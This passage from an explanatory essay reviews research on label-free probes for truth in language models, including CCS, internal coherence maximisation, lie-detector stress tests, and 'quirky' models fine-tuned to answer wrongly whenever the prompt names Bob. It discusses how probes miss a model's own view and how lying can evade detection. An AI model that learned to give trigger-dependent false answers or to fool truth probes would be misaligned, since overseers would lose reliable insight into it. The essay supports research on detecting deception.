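| Another feature that is easy to recognise | 0.95 | −5 |

If none of the three label sets contains a contradiction, ICM selects the one for the feature that is easiest to recognise. It therefore rules out absurd competing features but not plausible ones.

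Wen and colleagues showed one limit of ICM with a task they expected to be impossible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the word "sun", and they labelled that poem the better one. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. Their explanation is that a preference for the sun isn't salient, because it is unrelated to the model's concept of a poem's quality.

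This failure differs from the one on the political statements in LIAR, where the prompt named the wanted feature but another one displaced it. In the poem task, nothing indicated that the sun was the wanted feature, so any method that relied on the description alone should have failed, and success would have been suspicious. Labels based on the sun would probably have scored well, since a model that had seen enough of them could guess the rule, but nothing would have led the search to them. With the CCS loss too, a solution can score well without being the one the method finds.

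Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy with far less compute. ICM's performance on LIAR and Civil Comments is therefore unknown, and its results on ordinary tasks have been hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, a dataset of answers from AI assistants, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that on TruthfulQA, the rule for spotting contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match, so some of ICM's accuracy there may come from leaked information.

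A later study, *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), supports the view that ICM works by finding one coherent concept. It compared ICM's labels with equally accurate but less coherent labels. On two sets of opinion-survey questions, ICM's labels led to answers about eight points more accurate. This is encouraging for surveys, where the aim is to recover somebody's opinion, but mixed for finding truth, since an opinion can be coherent and wrong.

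### Tests on newer models

Other work from 2026 examines related failures, some of it in more recent models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) trained CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general factual questions asked on their own. After longer conversations, these probes often classified even such general questions worse than chance. Supervised probes showed similar reversals. The competing feature here is absent from the training data. A probe that separates true from false in one setting can reverse them in another, and a user who had checked it only in the first setting would have no warning.

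*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested lie and truth probes on models playing characters. One lie probe that had been stable on a Llama model scored 0.735 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.672 on Gemma 4 31B. On Gemma 4, it scored only 0.215 when the text was supplied in advance instead of written by the model. Using newer and larger models did not remove the problem. But the paper's own probe, built on the same basic training data, scored at least 0.900 on all three models, so such failures may depend a good deal on how the probe is built.

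*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for methods that need few labels. It compared lies with honest denials in exactly the same words, so wording could not distinguish them. The main directions based on personas did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen models. But a direction built from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer separated lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. Building this direction required no labelled lies, only knowledge of which questions were unanswerable.

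## The reply that truth is one of a few candidates

A defender of label-free probes can accept every failure described so far and reply that if only a few features in a model behave like truth, one could collect them all and then work out which is the right one. Burns (2022) made this argument in *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, published the same month as the CCS paper. The post came a year before the experiments with Alice, and Burns does not seem to have published a direct reply to them.

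### Burns's argument

The argument is about a future model, "GPT-n", that knows far more than people do. Burns assumes that this model doesn't actively hide what it represents. Since it still predicts human text, it would presumably have a feature for what a human would say, and Burns agreed that CCS might well find that feature instead of truth. The proposed way out has five steps:

1. GPT-n will represent whether a statement is actually true, even if no human knows. After a series of very hard questions with correct answers, a good predictor should continue with correct answers, and tracking truth helps it do so.
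2. It will consistently represent only a few other "truth-like" features. It has little reason to work out whether Bill Gates would accept a statement, for example, unless the prompt asks.
3. A method like CCS can list these features by finding one with a low loss, then another that is decorrelated with the first, and so on.
4. Truth will be on the list, so only a little more information is needed to pick it out. One bit decides between two candidates and ten bits between 1,024. Burns expected to need one to three.
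5. Tests without labels can supply those bits.

Burns sketched two such tests. The first, which Beth Barnes suggested, uses questions too hard for any human. The feature for human opinion should be close to 50/50 on these, while the feature for the model's own view should be confident. The second is for a model that also simulates a dishonest AI system. A liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so its representations should make it easier to predict where the two views disagree.

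The second test would miss a character who is sincerely wrong, since that character has no lies to keep track of. The problem with the first test is that the confidence term in the CCS loss rewards extreme outputs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. Training the probe on easier questions and using the hard ones only for the comparison might avoid this.

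The experiments with Alice don't refute step 2, because their prompts draw attention to her views, which is the exception Burns allowed for with Bill Gates. The failed experiment with political beliefs would have been a better test.

Burns also guessed that the models of 2022 had a feature for what a human would say is true but no separate one for their own view. If so, neither the experiments on Chinchilla nor the original successes of CCS can test the central claim. Burns acknowledged that the CCS paper did not show that the method could tell a model's beliefs from human opinion.

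### Too many agents to list

Farquhar and colleagues reply that language models can represent a great many features. The beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions would all help predict text on the internet. A network has room for them in principle, because it can hold more features than it has activations if it uses directions that are only nearly at right angles.

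In the post accompanying the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that a very capable model could also simulate other capable AI systems. It might represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong about the question being probed, because imagining what would follow if one were wrong is a useful way to reason. Such an agent could be confident about questions no human can answer, so Barnes's test would not rule it out. They also expect some features, which may include the model's own view, to appear only with certain prompts. If so, a list of features made with the wrong prompt would omit that view.

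They acknowledge that these are conceptual reasons without solid empirical evidence. The number of candidates may also matter less than the dispute suggests. If the candidates gave unrelated answers, ten well-chosen questions with known answers could be enough to pick out one of 1,024. But known answers can't be used to tell even two candidates apart if they differ only on questions people can't check. The post makes a similar point about people who only want true predictions and don't care what the model "believes".

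Step 3 has a related difficulty. If human opinion matches the truth on 90% of a balanced set of questions, the correlation between the two is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A search that finds human opinion first, and then requires the next feature to be uncorrelated with it, would miss truth. Using only questions that no human can answer would reduce the correlation, but the model would have to know the answers.

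### What would change their minds

In a poll about their conclusions, five of the six authors gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS is unlikely to help directly in implementing alignment strategies, and 70% that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. The lower figure leaves a fair chance that the kind of improved method Burns had in mind could help.

Farquhar and colleagues list three things that would make them substantially more optimistic:

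- a demonstration, from the workings of the network, that an agent's own knowledge is encoded differently from simulated knowledge
- a loss, needing no labels, whose logical structure gives a strong reason to expect it to find the agent's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has recovered.

They find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently, but they tried and failed to find a property that would exploit this. The third item is close to their main disagreement with the CCS paper. They see no evidence that CCS has ever recovered a model's own knowledge rather than a simulated character's. If they are right, step 4 is unsupported, because a short list is useful only if truth is on it.

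Burns later helped to develop internal coherence maximisation, a 2025 method that does not list candidate features. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, says that people still have to supply something like a description of the task, because the method gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves. The method has a narrower aim than identifying what a model believes.

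### Twenty probes, or one feature twenty times

Fabien Roger tried a version of the listing step in 2023, in the experiments for *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy fell only slightly over the series. Combinations of good probes were often good too. Roger therefore estimated that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, one for including or leaving out each direction. That gives about a million combinations, compared with the two to eight candidates Burns expected.

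Burns, one of the CCS authors, replied under the post that many probes do not necessarily mean many different features. Suppose 20 activations each contain the same truth signal plus a little noise of their own. Each one makes an accurate probe, and the 20 directions are at right angles to each other. But they all sort the questions in nearly the same way, so for Burns's purposes they count as one candidate.

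I'd expect the answers to settle this better than the angles.

Two probes that are each right on 91% of questions could agree on between 82% and 100% of them, and would agree on about 84% if their mistakes were independent. Agreement close to 100% would support the CCS author's reading. Roger's post gives the accuracy of the 20 probes but not how often they agree.

Another of Roger's results may support that reading less than it first seemed to. When Roger removed a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. The CCS author took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. Other commenters pointed out, and Roger mostly agreed, that the drop may simply follow from linear algebra. Once that direction is removed, the two groups have the same average, so a linear classifier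 usually can't separate them well, however many features there were.

Roger also used only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. In these datasets, truth and informed human opinion nearly always match, so all 20 probes could be tracking either one.

The ranked list of directions that Schouten and Bloem found for COPA is closer to what Burns proposed. The better candidate ranked below pleasantness, but recognising it required labels.

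### Plain sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model, using pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
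| Last | 0.009 | 55% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 57% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

In the first two rows, the probe labels almost every plain sentence true and almost every negated one false. These labels are confident and consistent, but only about half of the plain sentences are true. At the eighth layer from the end, the probe reached a low loss in some other way, which the paper does not identify.

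Normalisation should have hidden the negation, but the figures in the table come from a small neural network with 100 hidden units, not a linear probe. After normalisation, plain and negated sentences have the same average activations, so a linear probe would give both the same average score before the sigmoid and could hardly produce averages of 0.99 and 0.01. A non-linear probe can use other differences between the groups, such as how their activations are spread. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other variants they tried, so this explanation may not cover every case of low accuracy.

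They also argue that coherence can't isolate truth in principle. For any statement x and any property P, the laws of probability give

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

So "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as "true". This argument is weaker against CCS than it looks, because a CCS probe reads the same feature from both a statement and its negation. If the statement is an obscure truth, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so the probe outputs 0 for both and incurs a consistency penalty of 1. Consistency therefore excludes some candidates, which is a small point in Burns's favour, but it doesn't exclude the opinion of someone who, like Alice, has a view on every question.

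Training with labels did not solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on plain statements about several subjects. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on plain scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones. They had apparently learned something that matches truth in plain statements but tends to match falsehood in negated ones.

### Could the probes see past Bob?

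In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that had learned both a right and a wrong way to answer. A model should answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic error if it contains Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47.

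In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's and Alice's performance a probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor of 0.53 is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The table shows the averages.

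| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA on pair differences | 54% | 36% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | Not tested |

The label-free probes still recovered much of the truth in Bob's contexts, where the models' answers were untruthful. A recovery of 54% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. CCS and PCA also rarely switched to following the model's output, while supervised probes on later layers sometimes did. This is probably the best evidence for the defence, because it shows that a label-free search can recover right answers when the output is wrong.

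But the higher figures depend on knowing which questions are easy and in which contexts the model answers truthfully. When Mallen and colleagues trained the probes on all the data, as one would without that knowledge, most of CCS's advantage over the floor disappeared. They conclude that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. The cause of the drop is uncertain because the full data added both Bob's contexts and harder questions. Bob's contexts separate the correct answer from the expected one, which may give the probes another strong feature to pick up instead of truth. The model may also represent truth more weakly on hard questions.

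The wording of the prompts mattered a great deal too. These are the recovery figures for Mistral 7B:

| Method and training data | One wording | Many wordings | Many wordings, with a standard final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| PCA, Alice's easy questions | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| PCA, all questions | 35% | −5% | 67% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, Alice's easy questions | 87% | 83% | 65% |

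With a mixture of wordings, CCS and PCA fell to about the level of Bob's answers, while the supervised probe lost little. When every prompt ended with "Is the statement factually correct?", the label-free methods recovered, and PCA did as well on all the data as on the selected part. A suitable prompt can therefore sometimes remove the need to know when the model is truthful.

The evidence on step 2 is mixed. Probes trained on Bob's answers did not simply switch to Alice's when the prompt named her, which suggests that a model can still represent the view of an absent character. But each model had learned only two characters, and fine-tuning did not require it to fit many others into the same limited space. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that an ordinary model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows in most contexts. Burns had much the same intuition about Bill Gates.

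The experiment can't show whether any of these probes found the model's own view. The correct answers are also Alice's, so a probe that tracked her answers would get the same score.

### Keeping the contrast pairs

A more modest defence is to drop the CCS loss and keep the contrast pairs. Emmons's comparison had already suggested that the pairs accounted for most of the method's success, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that they may still be useful for interpreting models. In a long review posted under Burns's essay in January 2024, one commenter similarly called plain CCS not particularly promising but encouraged more work on the problem.

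Results from the quirky models offer some support. Logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap without contrast pairs and 75% with them, and a simpler supervised method recovered 69% without them and 72% with them. Part of the gain could come from reading a different token, since the probes without pairs read the end of the prompt and those with pairs read the answer.

These gains are for probes trained with labels. Without labels, the pairs bring out distractors as well as truth, and cluster normalisation removes only some of the distractors. The pairs are useful, but they don't give us a reason to expect a label-free probe to find truth.

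### Does a base model have a view of its own?

A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues objects that the experiments looked for something Chinchilla could not have, a view of its own. Chinchilla is a base model, trained only to predict human text, and the commenter argues that such a model contains only simulated people. It might develop its own view later, when further training gets it to play a consistent assistant. The commenter thinks the closest thing in a base model would be a sort of average human opinion, before any adjustment for who is speaking, and would look for it in the middle layers.

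If this is right, CCS can't have found a base model's own view even where it succeeded. That would also make the first item on Farquhar and colleagues' list harder to satisfy. They note that a model that only simulates is even less likely to store its own knowledge differently.

The practical failure remains in any case, since one doesn't need a theory of belief to say whether a film review is positive.

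Levinstein and Herrmann reject the more general argument that a system trained to predict words can't have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true may help with prediction, so they consider the question largely empirical. They draw on three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for a pattern of activations to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. Probe accuracy is evidence mainly for the first. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle but aren't what he believes.

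The quirky models partly fit the commenter's picture. In their middle layers, probes tended to follow the correct answer even when the prompt named Bob, but in later layers some followed the model's output instead. Farquhar and colleagues found no such middle layer in Chinchilla, but they tested only opinions stated in the prompt, whereas a quirky model has to work out Bob's wrong answer itself. Fine-tuning had taught the quirky models to answer both correctly and as Bob would, so an ordinary base model may not show the same pattern across its layers.
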